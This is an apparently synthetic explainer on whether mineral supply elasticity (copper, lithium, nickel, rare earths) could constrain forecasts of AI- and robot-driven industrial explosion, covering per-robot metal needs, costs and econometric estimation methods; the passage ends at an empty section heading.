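# Mineral supply elasticity and forecasts of AI-driven industrial growth

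## The growth forecasts and the mineral objection

The price elasticity of supply of a mineral is the percentage change in the quantity produced for a 1% change in price, over a stated number of years. Economists use it mostly to study commodity booms, but it also matters for forecasts of an industrial explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing growth of physical output as robots build more robots and factories. That growth would require lithium and nickel for batteries, rare earths for the magnets in robot joints, and copper for motors, cables and transformers. Mines have responded slowly to demand in the past. If they continue to do so, the supply of metal could limit how fast output grows.

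The claim at issue is that if AI and robots become able to do the work that people do now, industrial output will then double every year or two, and mineral supply will not prevent it. Someone who doubts that AI and robots will become this capable can still ask whether the rest follows.

### The forecasts

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect the world's stock of robots to double in about a year at first, given today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct it. Their main estimate starts from US manufacturing, which each year adds value worth about half of its physical capital. That ratio suggests a doubling in two years, and they expect better management by AI to shorten that. The margin is wide, since they also write "a few years" in their appendix. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*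 (2025) goes further and treats a doubling of the robot population within months as a serious possibility.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, arrives at a similar figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy with the production methods of 2017 could double its output roughly every year. This is the fastest an economy can grow with fixed production methods if it reinvests all its output. An economy that reinvested half would double every 20 months. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them.

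Most economists who have estimated AI's effect expect far less. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by at most 0.66% over ten years. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the figure was 0.55% in June 2026, with GDP 1% to 1.5% higher. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, take growth of 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and call rates above 10% extremely unlikely.

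Doubling times show the gap clearly. A quantity growing continuously at a rate g doubles in 0.69/g years, so an economy doubles in about 28 years at 2.5% annual growth and in about 15 at 4.5%. The comparison is loose because the survey asked about GDP, while Binder counts physical output. Binder declines to convert it to GDP, arguing that an industrial explosion would upend the prices that any conversion relies on.

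Part of the disagreement is about how much work machines will do. Acemoglu expects firms to find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, whereas Binder assumes that machines do everything. Economists who also assume full automation can reach conclusions much closer to Binder's. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that it would dramatically raise the growth rate. One reader who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, remarked that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

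But the condition cannot explain the whole gap. The survey included a scenario in which robots perform every task in autonomous factories by 2030. According to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the 69 economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average, and their median growth forecast for 2050 if it happened was only 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. Some of them cited energy, chips and "other commodities" as a cap on growth when explaining their forecasts.

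Jones and Tonetti offer a general reason for such caution, which they call "weak links". When tasks substitute poorly for one another, the slowest-improving task holds back total output, even after machines have taken over most of the others. In their preliminary model, faster automation adds only 4% to output by 2040. Their weak link is human labour, whereas in the mineral objection it is mining. Robots may remove the shortage of workers, but factories still need a supply of copper.

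### From ore to metal

Ore is rock that holds enough metal to be worth mining. Copper ore mined today averages roughly 0.5% copper. A mill grinds it and separates out a concentrate of about 30% copper, which a smelter and refinery turn into nearly pure metal. A tonne of copper therefore takes at least 200 tonnes of ore but little more than three tonnes of concentrate, so mills are built beside mines, while smelters can be on another continent. Lithium, nickel and rare earths also need processing between the mine and the factory, though the chemistry differs.

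Each stage of mineral supply has its own capacity, so more ore yields no more metal if the refineries are full. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI’s Hidden Mineral Crisis* that power infrastructure, electrical equipment and processing capacity constrain AI data centres more than chips do.

Reserves are the metal in the ground that miners can extract at a profit today. Resources also include known or inferred metal that they cannot yet extract profitably. For copper, the US Geological Survey counts about 980 million tonnes of reserves and 2.1 billion tonnes of identified resources, against mine output of about 23 million tonnes a year. At that rate, reserves would last about 43 years if nothing were added to them. But companies have little reason to confirm ore that they will not mine for half a century, and a higher price or a better process moves metal from resources into reserves.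 Arndt and Philibert (2025), writing for the French think tank IFRI, point out that copper reserves and resources have both kept growing over time.

Some metals are by-products, recovered while mining another metal, so their output depends mainly on the other metal's price. Cobalt, for example, comes almost entirely from copper and nickel mines. If cobalt brought in 5% of a mine's revenue, doubling its price would raise that revenue by only 5%, which would give the owner little reason to expand the mine.

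Rare earths have a related problem because they occur mixed together in the same ore. The relevant ones go into neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets, the strong permanent magnets in robot joints and electric vehicles. They are the light rare earths neodymium and praseodymium (together NdPr) and the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers add for heat resistance. A humanoid robot may need 30 or more motors with such magnets, according to S&P Global (2026).

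### How output responds to price

The elasticity of supply is a ratio:

elasticity of supply = (% change in quantity produced) ÷ (% change in price)

The elasticity of demand is the same ratio for the quantity buyers want. It is negative because when a metal becomes more expensive, buyers use less of it or substitute another, such as aluminium for copper in power cables. The size of a price change depends on both elasticities.

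Suppose a demand shock raises the quantity buyers want at any given price by 10%, the elasticity of supply is 0.2 and the elasticity of demand is −0.3. To bring supply and demand back into balance, the price must rise by the size of the shock divided by the sum of the elasticities, ignoring the minus sign, which is 20% (10% ÷ 0.5). Producers then supply 4% more metal (0.2 × 20%), and buyers forgo the other 6% they would have bought at the old price. If the elasticity of supply later rises to 0.7, the same shock leaves the price only 10% above its starting point and output 7% higher.

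That arithmetic works only for small changes. For a doubling, the usual assumption is that the ratio of new to old output equals the ratio of new to old price raised to the power of the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.7, the price must then rise 2.7-fold to double output. With an elasticity of 0.2, it must rise 32-fold, at which point most buyers would have left the market and the elasticity would no longer be a useful guide. A modest difference in elasticity can therefore make a forecast look absurd rather than just expensive.

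Supply elasticity depends heavily on how long producers have had to react. The short-run elasticity measures the response from existing mines within about a year or two. Their owners can add shifts, postpone a closure or process ore they had set aside, but mines cost so much to build that most owners already run them near capacity. The long-run elasticity measures the response after new mines have had time to open. According to S&P Global, mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 had an average lead time of 17.9 years, measured from the discovery of the deposit to first commercial production. Construction is only the last part of that period.

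The usual meaning of "long run" is hard to apply to these forecasts. When an economist measures a long-run elasticity over ten years of ordinary history, output grows by perhaps a third or a half in that time. If output doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold over the same period. The long run, in the miner's sense, may arrive after the industrial explosion has happened or failed to happen.

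The cause of a price rise also matters, because only demand shocks show how producers respond to buyers who want more. When a strike or an export ban cuts supply, the price rises while output falls, and someone who grouped these episodes with demand shocks could conclude that mines produce less when prices are high.

### Ceiling, delay or higher cost

People who say that minerals constrain growth may mean any of three things. The first is a physical ceiling, a quantity of metal that supply can't exceed at any price or after any wait. The second is a delay, when the metal exists and is worth mining but the mines or refineries aren't ready. The third is a higher cost, when the metal arrives on time but each tonne takes more machinery, energy and work.

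The oldest form of the objection is that finite mineral supplies put a ceiling on growth. In 1972 the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* projected that exponential demand would exhaust key resources within decades, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that the AI build-out may finally push demand to that ceiling. It cites the mining executive Robert Friedland, who says that 3% economic growth alone would require as much copper in the next two decades as people have mined in the past ten thousand years. That total is roughly 800 million tonnes, which is less than today's reserves, so his comparison is about how fast miners must dig and doesn't show that copper will run out.

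Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* accepts that exponential growth eventually reaches a ceiling, and considers whether that ceiling will come soon enough to prevent the acceleration. If copper use doubled every year from today's level, with no recycling or substitution, present reserves would run out in the sixth year and identified resources in the seventh. Finding twice as much ore would add one more year. By the sixth year, annual output would be 32 times today's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the resources now in use could not support 30 times today's GDP and concludes that "profound things have to happen" on the way there. A ceiling at that level would matter a great deal for a forecast of ten doublings but hardly at all for a forecast of the first two.

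Mineral supplies could be large enough to support AI-driven industrial growth but still expand too slowly to keep pace with it. The analysts in the S&P Global report think material reserves are sufficient for strong demand from robotics, but that new sources would take years to come online. Davidson and Hadshar guess that raw materials will not be a bottleneck, because efficiency, substitution and better mining have always overcome shortages before. That record is good evidence against a fixed limit on supply, but it comes from a world economy that grew by a few per cent a year, in which miners had decades to adjust. It is much weaker evidence that they could keep up with annual doubling.

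Long construction times alone do not permanently limit how fast mine output can grow. Suppose a mine takes three years to build and industry wants mine output to double annually. Output three years from now must be eight times today's, so builders must already have new capacity under construction equal to seven times that of all the mines now working. Investors would have to make this enormous commitment before the demand appeared, so the difficulty lies in anticipating demand and financing construction.

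Cost arguments have a similar gap. Binder observes that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would do little to slow growth. If the cost of mining tripled, the economy would have to divert roughly another 2% of its output to mining. This is a strong answer to the higher-cost objection, but it assumes that the extra spending produces more metal. If no additional copper were available at any price for five years, half-built factories that needed it could not be finished during that time, however small copper's share of their budgets.

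Projected shortages can mislead in the same way. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's baseline projection for 2035, in which supply falls short of demand by 32% for lithium and 25% for copper. Buyers cannot use metal that nobody has produced, so the price rises until more mining, less use or both close the gap. The projected gap measures pressure on the market, and the elasticities determine how much of that pressure leads to delay and how much to higher costs.

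A price spike is also ambiguous. NdPr oxide roughly doubled in price between July 2025 and February 2026. Chris Berry, a metals adviser interviewed by S&P Global, took this as a sign that manufacturers were aggressively seeking supplies. That is plausible, but stockpiling or lost supply could equally have caused the increase.

### The order of the test

A test of any of these forecasts has to start by converting output into tonnes of minerals, because a growth rate for "output" cannot be compared with a mine's production. The factories, grids and robots in the forecast each need a certain amount of copper, lithium, nickel and rare earths per year. A supply elasticity for a stated number of years then converts the extra tonnes into a price rise. That elasticity can be checked against the historical record, including the shorter booms in battery metals and rare earths and the supercycles, which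 are decades-long rises and falls of commodity prices around their trend that usually accompany the industrialisation of large economies. The next step is to account for lead times, since a new mine cannot help a forecast if it opens after the decisive years. The resulting cost and delay both go into a growth model to estimate how much of the forecast growth survives. Only then can we judge whether minerals cap the growth, postpone it or make it more expensive.

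## Turning a forecast into tonnes of metal

The metal needed to meet a forecast is the number of machines to be built in a year multiplied by the metal in each one, plus the metal in the factories, power lines and data centres that support them. This total can then be compared with current world output. For example, ten million humanoid robots a year, with 8 kg of copper each, would take 80,000 tonnes, or about 0.3% of what mines now produce. The supporting infrastructure takes far more metal, but the amount is harder to count.

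Mine output is measured in tonnes per year, so it should be compared with the metal needed for the robots built each year (a flow), not for all the robots in use (a stock). Forecasters often give the stock. Elon Musk, for example, expects 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040, and a February 2026 article by S&P Global gave two estimates of the copper they would need. Ryan Castilloux, who runs the research firm Adamas Intelligence, estimated four times current annual world production. S&P Global's own analysts estimated 16.5 million tonnes, about 70% of current annual mine output. Castilloux's estimate is more than five times as large, but it covers the copper in all 10 billion robots, while the analysts' estimate covers only the robots built during 2040.

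Getting from a stock to a flow requires an assumption about growth. If production has long doubled every T years and nobody has scrapped any robots, then:

share of all robots that were built in the latest year = 1 − 2^(−1/T)

If the number of robots doubles every year, half of them are less than a year old. If it doubles every two years, the share is 29%, and at the 28-year doubling time of ordinary economic growth it is 2.4%. The same number of robots in use therefore requires far more newly mined metal each year if the growth was fast. Replacing worn-out robots adds to this demand, since a billion robots that each last ten years need about 100 million replacements a year.

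### How many robots factories could build

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They put 2025 production at about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but they don't trust this trend because it started from a tiny base and the robots are mostly for research and marketing. They have more confidence in the ten-month doubling time of four-legged robots, which already do useful inspection and security work. Production of robotic arms, the most mature type, doubles only every eight years.

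They look mainly at wars to see what a demand shock could do. The table gives the factor by which production grew each year before and after each shock.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
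| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the ratio was between 1.4 and 2.2. Synthetic rubber grew faster, but it started from almost nothing, and the industry took four years to build even with government money and wartime urgency. A similar acceleration today would give doubling times of 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots and 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots. For humanoids, they assume the shock comes at the end of 2027, when production has reached about 200,000 a year, so production at the end of 2030 would be 10 to 30 million a year. They are unsure whether the comparison with wartime makes these forecasts too optimistic or too pessimistic. Demand for robots that can replace workers could be far larger than demand for tanks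 was, but wartime governments could order whole industries to convert to war production.

Their second method, which starts from factories and parts, gives lower numbers. A new robot factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Building 10 million humanoids a year would need floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. 40,000 people could build these factories, and perhaps 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

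Parts are a tighter limit. For each component, Denain and Rivière divided current world production by the number in one humanoid, as though robot makers could buy all of it. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that robot production could grow tenfold or even a hundredfold without straining supply. Current production would provide enough servo motors for about 4.5 million humanoids a year and enough torque sensors for 1.25 million. Precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint, would run out first. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so production could not exceed 500,000 humanoids a year. They make 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and a humanoid needs four, which gives the same limit.

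Even so, 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids built in 2025, and reducers are not especially hard to make. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Taking factories and parts together, they consider production of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

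These estimates assume that human engineers and workers carry out the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build robots, so they are best read as a starting point for an industrial explosion. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) associates 1 billion humanoids in use by 2040 with production of 205 million a year, and 10 billion with 2.1 billion a year. If production started at 10 million a year and doubled annually, it would reach the lower rate in a little over four years and the higher one in less than eight.

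### The metal in one robot

The most careful estimate for rare earths comes from Alden's *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, an analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation. Published estimates put the NdFeB magnets in a humanoid robot at 2 to 4.5 kg, and Argus Media gives the industry's figure as 3.5 to 4 kg. Their dysprosium content depends on the temperature the magnets must withstand. Robot makers don't publish the magnet grades they use, so Alden infers two middle grades, H and SH, from the temperature limits of a motor designed for robot joints.

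According to US Department of Energy figures, a kilogram of H-grade magnet contains 28 g of dysprosium and 272 g of NdPr, and a kilogram of SH-grade contains 42 g and 258 g. Manufacturers can now reach the same grade with about half the dysprosium by concentrating it at the boundaries between the magnet's crystal grains, where it matters most. Alden therefore replaces half the dysprosium with NdPr and assumes an equal split between the grades. A kilogram of magnet then contains about 17.5 g of dysprosium and 283 g of NdPr, so a robot contains 35 to 79 g of dysprosium and 0.57 to 1.3 kg of NdPr. The dysprosium figure is less certain, because robots that ran one grade hotter or cooler would need up to 50% more or less.

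The Bank of America Institute projects 10 million robots a year for 2035. Making them would take about 9,000 tonnes of NdPr, a tenth of the 87,000 tonnes sold in 2024, and about 12% of the world's heavy magnet rare earths. (Alden counts a kilogram of terbium as 2.5 kg of dysprosium because it provides as much heat resistance.) Goldman Sachs's base case of 1.4 million robots would take only 1.7% of the heavy rare earths. Electric vehicles already take about 31%, as much as 26 million robots would. An average electric vehicle has only 1.4 kg of magnets, but its magnets run hotter than a robot's and need much more dysprosium per kilogram.

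World production of all rare earths was 390,000 tonnes in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS). The NdPr for 10 million robots would be little more than 2% of that total. This comparison makes the demand look too small, because most of the total consists of elements that are no use in these magnets.

Magnets and reducers are also partly interchangeable. With more gearing, a small motor can do the work of a large one, so robots with high gear ratios are at the 2 kg end of the range. Many Chinese humanoids have large motors and little gearing, which puts them near 4.5 kg but saves on expensive reducers. Alden argues that reducers are not a bottleneck for Western manufacturers. If Denain and Rivière are right that reducers are a bottleneck globally, designers could use fewer of them and more magnets, which would shift demand from gears to mined rare earths.

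S&P Global estimates that a humanoid contains 4 to 8 kg of copper: 2 to 3.5 kg in motors, 1 to 2 kg in wiring and the rest in the battery, sensors and chips. Its projections for 2040 use 8 kg. Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots* estimates that those robots would need four times current annual mine output of copper, which works out to about 9 kg each. Because "four times" is rounded, this is consistent with S&P's 8 kg.

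Their yearly totals still differ because they assume different growth. Adamas Intelligence starts from 5 million robots a year in 2030 and doubles production annually, so nearly 5 billion of the 10 billion robots are built in 2040 alone. Those robots would need about twice today's copper output. S&P Global assumes that production ramps up over ten years and levels off towards the end, with 2.1 billion robots built in 2040, which would need the 16.5 million tonnes. Neither total is a forecast. Adamas sees no realistic way to reach 10 billion robots by 2040 and expects production to be less than 1% of the amount in its calculation.

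The same method works for battery metals. Adamas puts the lithium in 10 billion robots at 14 times annual world production, and the nickel at 4 times. Mines produced 222,000 tonnes of lithium in 2024, according to USGS data reproduced by TrueSource Metals, so each robot would contain about 0.3 kg of lithium. World nickel output is a little under 4 million tonnes a year, so each robot would contain about 1.5 kg of nickel.

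Industry-wide battery data provide a rough check on the lithium estimate. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* puts battery demand in 2025 at just over 1.5 billion kWh. Mines produced 290,000 tonnes of lithium, and batteries accounted for 88% of lithium use, so each kWh needed about 0.17 kg. At that rate, the 2.3 kWh pack in Tesla's Optimus robot would need 0.4 kg, slightly more than Adamas's figures imply, perhaps because some of the mined lithium was stockpiled or lost in processing.

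Battery chemistry and the number of packs per robot could change these numbers a good deal. Adamas assumes a nickel-rich battery, but the lithium iron phosphate batteries common in Chinese electric cars contain no nickel. A 2.3 kWh pack lasts about eight hours of mixed work, so an owner who wanted a robot to work day and night would buy at least one spare, which would at least double the lithium per robot.

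The table applies the per-robot figures to three rates of production. The rare earth figures are the midpoints of Alden's ranges.

| Metal | Per robot | World output per year | 10 million robots a year | 205 million a year | 2.1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 8 kg | 23 million t | 0.3% | 7% | 73% |
| Nickel | 1.5 kg | 3.8 million t | 0.4% | 8% | 83% |
| Lithium | 0.3 kg | 290,000 t | 1% | 21% | 2.2 times |
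| NdPr | 0.92 kg | 87,000 t | 11% | 2.2 times | 22 times |
| Dysprosium equivalent | 57 g | 4,700 t | 12% | 2.5 times | 25 times |

At the production rates that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for 2030, robots would hardly affect the markets for copper, nickel or lithium, but they would immediately affect the market for rare earths. After four or five further doublings of production, robots alone would need more than twice the current supply of rare earths.

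### What the metal costs

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd writes that humanoid robots cost about $100,000 each in early 2025 and expects the cost to fall by about 20% each time production doubles. At that rate, it would reach $30,000 after five or six doublings, when factories would be building roughly 400,000 a year. Musk has promised $20,000 to $25,000.

Copper is the easiest metal to price. Flanagan (2026) estimates in *Copper* that US mines produced about 1 million tonnes in 2025, worth $11 billion, or $11 a kilogram. *RANKED* (2026), a list of the largest copper mines, reports that the price reached a record $14.50 a kilogram in January 2026. At that price, 8 kg costs $116.

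NdPr oxide traded at about $120 a kilogram in early 2026. Making 0.92 kg of the metal takes just over a kilogram of oxide, which would cost about $130. The lithium in a robot is equivalent to about 1.6 kg of lithium carbonate, which would cost $22 at the 2024 price of $14 a kilogram in USGS's *Lithium* (2025). Nickel adds perhaps $25. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, a deliberately high assumption, the dysprosium would cost only $57.

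These five metals cost about $350 in total, a little over 1% of the price of a $30,000 robot. That excludes steel and aluminium, which are cheap, and the high cost of turning metal into parts. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* puts actuators, the motor assemblies that move the joints, at 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Most of the actuator cost is manufacturing. If all five metal prices rose tenfold, the robot would cost about $3,150 more, an increase of roughly 10%.

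Robot makers would therefore be slow to cut back when metal prices rose. If the design of the robot stays the same, economists can estimate their response from the metal's share of the cost:

elasticity of robot makers' demand for a metal = metal's share of the robot's cost × elasticity of demand for robots

Copper makes up about 0.4% of a robot's cost. Even if demand for robots were quite sensitive to price, with an elasticity of −2, robot makers' demand for copper would have an elasticity of only −0.008, so a doubling of the copper price would reduce their purchases by less than 1%.

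Some other buyers, such as carmakers, have much more reason to economise on copper. An average battery-electric car contains 72 kg of it, according to S&P Global, so a tenfold price rise from the January record would add about $9,400 to the cost of the car but only about $1,000 to that of the robot. Data centre builders, like robot makers, have less reason to economise, because copper accounts for at most 6% of a data centre's capital cost, according to the Canadian Mining Journal. In Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout pushes copper toward shortages analysts warn*, Charles Cooper of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie says that large data centre companies already outbid grid suppliers for transformers.

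Suppose robot makers want 11% of the world's NdPr, mines can't produce any more, and other buyers have an elasticity of demand of −0.3. The price must rise by roughly 50% before those buyers give up enough metal, and that increase adds about $65 to the cost of a robot. The car and wind turbine makers who lose the metal would notice the change far more than the robot makers.

Outbidding other buyers only moves metal from one user to another, though. If robot makers bought all the NdPr that the world now produces, they would have enough for about 95 million robots a year. The current supply of dysprosium and terbium would be enough for only about 82 million. Above 82 million, a robot maker's willingness to pay matters only if it leads to more metal or to a motor that needs less of it.

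### Factories, power lines and data centres

Robot makers also depend on some of the users they would outbid, since robots need electricity, computing and factories to work in. An eight-storey building contains about 20 tonnes of copper, as much as 2,500 robots. A kilometre of underground transmission line contains nearly as much.

S&P Global expects world copper demand to grow from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, not counting humanoid robots, which it estimates separately. The 28 million includes recycled copper, so it is higher than mine output. Of the 2025 demand, construction takes 7.5 million tonnes, machinery 6.8 million, power grids 4.3 million and vehicles 4 million. Half of the projected growth comes from electric vehicles, grids and renewable power. The 2040 total may be high, as the IEA expects demand to grow by only about 7 million tonnes over the same period.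 Several large mining companies and Google supported the S&P Global study, though S&P Global takes sole responsibility for its conclusions.

Data centres are a smaller part of the total than the study's title suggests. S&P Global expects their capacity to grow from about 150 gigawatts in 2025 to 550 in 2040, and their yearly copper demand to rise from 1.1 to 2.5 million tonnes, with a range of 1.7 to 2.7 million for 2040. The copper needed per megawatt of capacity ranges from 21 tonnes in a cryptocurrency facility with no backup equipment to 47 tonnes in a Chinese AI training centre with all equipment duplicated. AI training centres elsewhere need 39 tonnes, or 39 kg per kilowatt. A robot that relied on one kilowatt of data centre capacity for its computing would therefore need about five times as much copper in the data centre as in its own body.

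Other estimates are lower, partly because they cover different things. The Canadian Mining Journal expects data centres to use an average of 400,000 tonnes of copper a year over the next decade. FP Analytics (2025) cites an IEA figure of 512,000 tonnes by 2030, about 2% of world demand. Wood Mackenzie's 700,000 tonnes, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch*, is a cumulative total to 2030 rather than an annual figure, and it covers only the buildings and their internal power systems.

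Much of the disagreement concerns the power supply outside the building. Wood Mackenzie has since calculated that this infrastructure raises total metal demand to three or four times the amount used in the data centre itself (Jardim, 2026, *Grid infrastructure requirements reshape base metals demand outlook to 2040*). The total includes a great deal of aluminium, the usual metal for overhead lines.

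*Mineral demand from AI data centers* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models 20 materials and provides the best comparison for copper alone. According to Metal Radar's summary, transmission and distribution take 64% of the copper, which implies a total nearly three times the amount inside the facility. S&P Global attributes only 1 million of its 2.5 million tonnes to power supply, so its total is about 1.7 times the amount inside. In all of these models, an estimate that counted only the copper inside the data centre would be too low.

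The same is true of robots, on a larger scale. If industrial output doubled in a year with the same mix of products, copper use would also double, rising by 28 million tonnes. But an industrial explosion would not require twice as many homes, cars or air conditioners. If copper use doubled only in machinery, power grids, power plants, energy storage and data centres, it would rise by about 14 million tonnes, which is about 180 times the copper in 10 million robots. S&P Global expects the world to take fifteen years to add that much.

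Some forecasts imply a still larger increase, because they concern the stock of machines rather than yearly output. Suppose the copper in the world's machines and power systems grows by 3% a year, and another 3% is replaced as it wears out. Yearly copper use is then 6% of the stock. Doubling the stock within a year would take copper equal to 103% of the existing stock, about 17 times as much. Owners could postpone part of that demand by running their existing machines day and night. The 17-fold jump would occur only in the move from ordinary growth to yearly doubling. After that, yearly use would double along with the stock.

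Robots could, however, dominate demand for rare earths without any such expansion elsewhere. Adamas Intelligence expects robotics to become the largest source of demand for NdFeB magnets by 2040, even if manufacturers make fewer than 50 million humanoids a year.

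## Choosing an elasticity of supply

An elasticity of supply converts extra tonnes of demand into a price rise, but published estimates for copper alone range from about zero to 1.3 in the year that demand jumps. Much of that spread comes from how economists separate demand shocks from supply shocks and how long they allow for mines to respond.

### Why a plain regression fails

A rise in demand and a loss of supply both raise a mineral's price, but they move output in opposite directions. The elasticity of supply therefore can't be estimated from past data just by measuring how much output rose, on average, when the price did.

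Suppose the true elasticity of supply is 0.5 and the elasticity of demand is −0.3. A demand shock that raises the price by 10% then raises output by 5%. A strike that raises the price by 10% lowers output by 3%, because that is how much less buyers take at the higher price. If the two kinds of shock are unrelated, a plain regression produces a weighted average:

regression slope = (share of price variance due to demand shocks × elasticity of supply) + (share due to supply shocks × elasticity of demand)

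If each kind of shock causes half of the variance, the slope is 0.1, a fifth of the true elasticity of supply. If demand shocks cause only three-eighths of it, the slope is zero, and miners appear not to respond to prices.

The error is large in real data too. In *Critical Minerals*, a Banque de France working paper, Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues (2025) ran the regression both ways on the same mines. When they included all price changes, the elasticity was between 0.07 and 0.19, depending on how many years they allowed for supply to respond. When they included only the price changes they traced to demand for the particular mineral, it was between 0.26 and 0.92.

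### How to isolate demand shocks

The usual tool for separating the shocks is a structural vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts several series from the past values of all of them. Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer (2022), in *Energy Transition Metals*, built one for each of four metals. Each uses the previous four years of annual data to predict world economic activity (measured by freight rates for bulk cargo), world output of the metal, and its price after inflation. The difference between a year's actual and predicted figures is a surprise.

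Each surprise is a mixture of shocks. An unexpectedly high copper price might be due partly to a world boom, partly to a strike and partly to a rush to build power lines. We can write this as u = Bε, where u is the list of three surprises, ε is a list of three unrelated shocks, and B is a table of nine numbers showing how strongly each shock moves each series within the year. The variances and covariances of the surprises give only six equations for the nine numbers in B, so infinitely many versions of B fit the data equally well.

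Sign restrictions narrow the choice. Economic theory predicts the direction in which each shock should move each series at first:

| Shock | World economic activity | Output of the metal | Price of the metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher demand for all commodities | up | up | up |
| Higher supply of this metal | up | up | down |
| Higher demand for this metal alone | down | up | up |

A computer generates versions of B at random and discards those with the wrong signs. Boer and colleagues kept 1,000 that passed and reported the median result. The elasticity of supply is the response of output to the shock in the last row, divided by the response of the price to the same shock.

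They also used historical evidence to rule out implausible versions. For example, they required demand for electric car batteries to be the largest cause of the 2017 price rises in lithium and cobalt. Without the historical restrictions, their highest forecast price for lithium falls from about $18,000 to $11,000 a tonne.

The method is weak at short horizons because it keeps only the versions of B in which higher demand raises output within the year. The same-year elasticity is therefore always above zero, even if mines actually take longer to respond.

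The "down" in the last row also fits poorly with forecasts of an industrial explosion. Boer and colleagues reason that a higher metal price slightly slows the world economy, whereas in an industrial explosion demand for metals would soar because the economy was booming. They also tested a version that drops this assumption and instead identifies metal-specific demand by requiring that it not affect the price of cotton in the same year, since a general boom would raise that price too. The copper elasticities barely changed.

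### Estimates from world output

Boer and colleagues use data that start in 1879 for copper, 1900 for nickel, 1925 for cobalt and 1955 for lithium, and end in 2020 for all four. The table gives their main estimates.

| Metal | Elasticity in the same year | Elasticity after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Nickel | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| Cobalt | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Lithium | 1.25 | 2.01 |

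The first-year figures include extra recycling, and the 20-year figures include new mines and better extraction methods. Boer and colleagues attribute the high figures for lithium partly to producers who pump it from underground brine, because these producers can open a new site much sooner than copper miners.

Changing the model hardly affects the lithium estimates but substantially changes the copper estimates. If the data start in 1955, the 20-year elasticity of copper falls from 0.86 to 0.31. If world GDP replaces freight rates as the measure of economic activity, it falls to 0.20, no higher than in the first year. Boer and colleagues prefer the long series because it covers more booms and busts. That is a fair reason, but the long series also gives weight to a time when the industry was young. Copper output has grown by an average of 4.2% a year since 1880 but only 2.5% a year since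 1990.

They then estimated the prices needed to produce enough metal for the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario. Between 2020 and 2040, consumption in that scenario doubles for copper, quadruples for nickel, and grows sixfold for cobalt and more than twentyfold for lithium. The copper price rises by about a third from its 2020 level, and the other three prices rise by several hundred per cent. Most prices peak around 2030 at levels similar to past peaks, but prices stay high for roughly a decade, much longer than before. Revenue from the four metals totals $11 trillion over the 20 years, nearly four times as much as in the previous two decades. Boer and colleagues kept these headline results in the version published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2024.

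Miller and Martínez (2026) say in *The changing dynamics in global metal markets* that no one else has made a quantitative forecast of these prices, so there is little to compare theirs with. In their forecast, the median copper price peaks at $8,107 a tonne in 2020 dollars, or at $22,030 in the version with world GDP. The actual price reached $14,500 in January 2026, well above the lower figure even after adjusting for inflation. This is a reason not to rely on the higher elasticity alone, though it doesn't refute the forecast, because the record was a brief spike and the forecast is for yearly averages.

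### Estimates from individual mines

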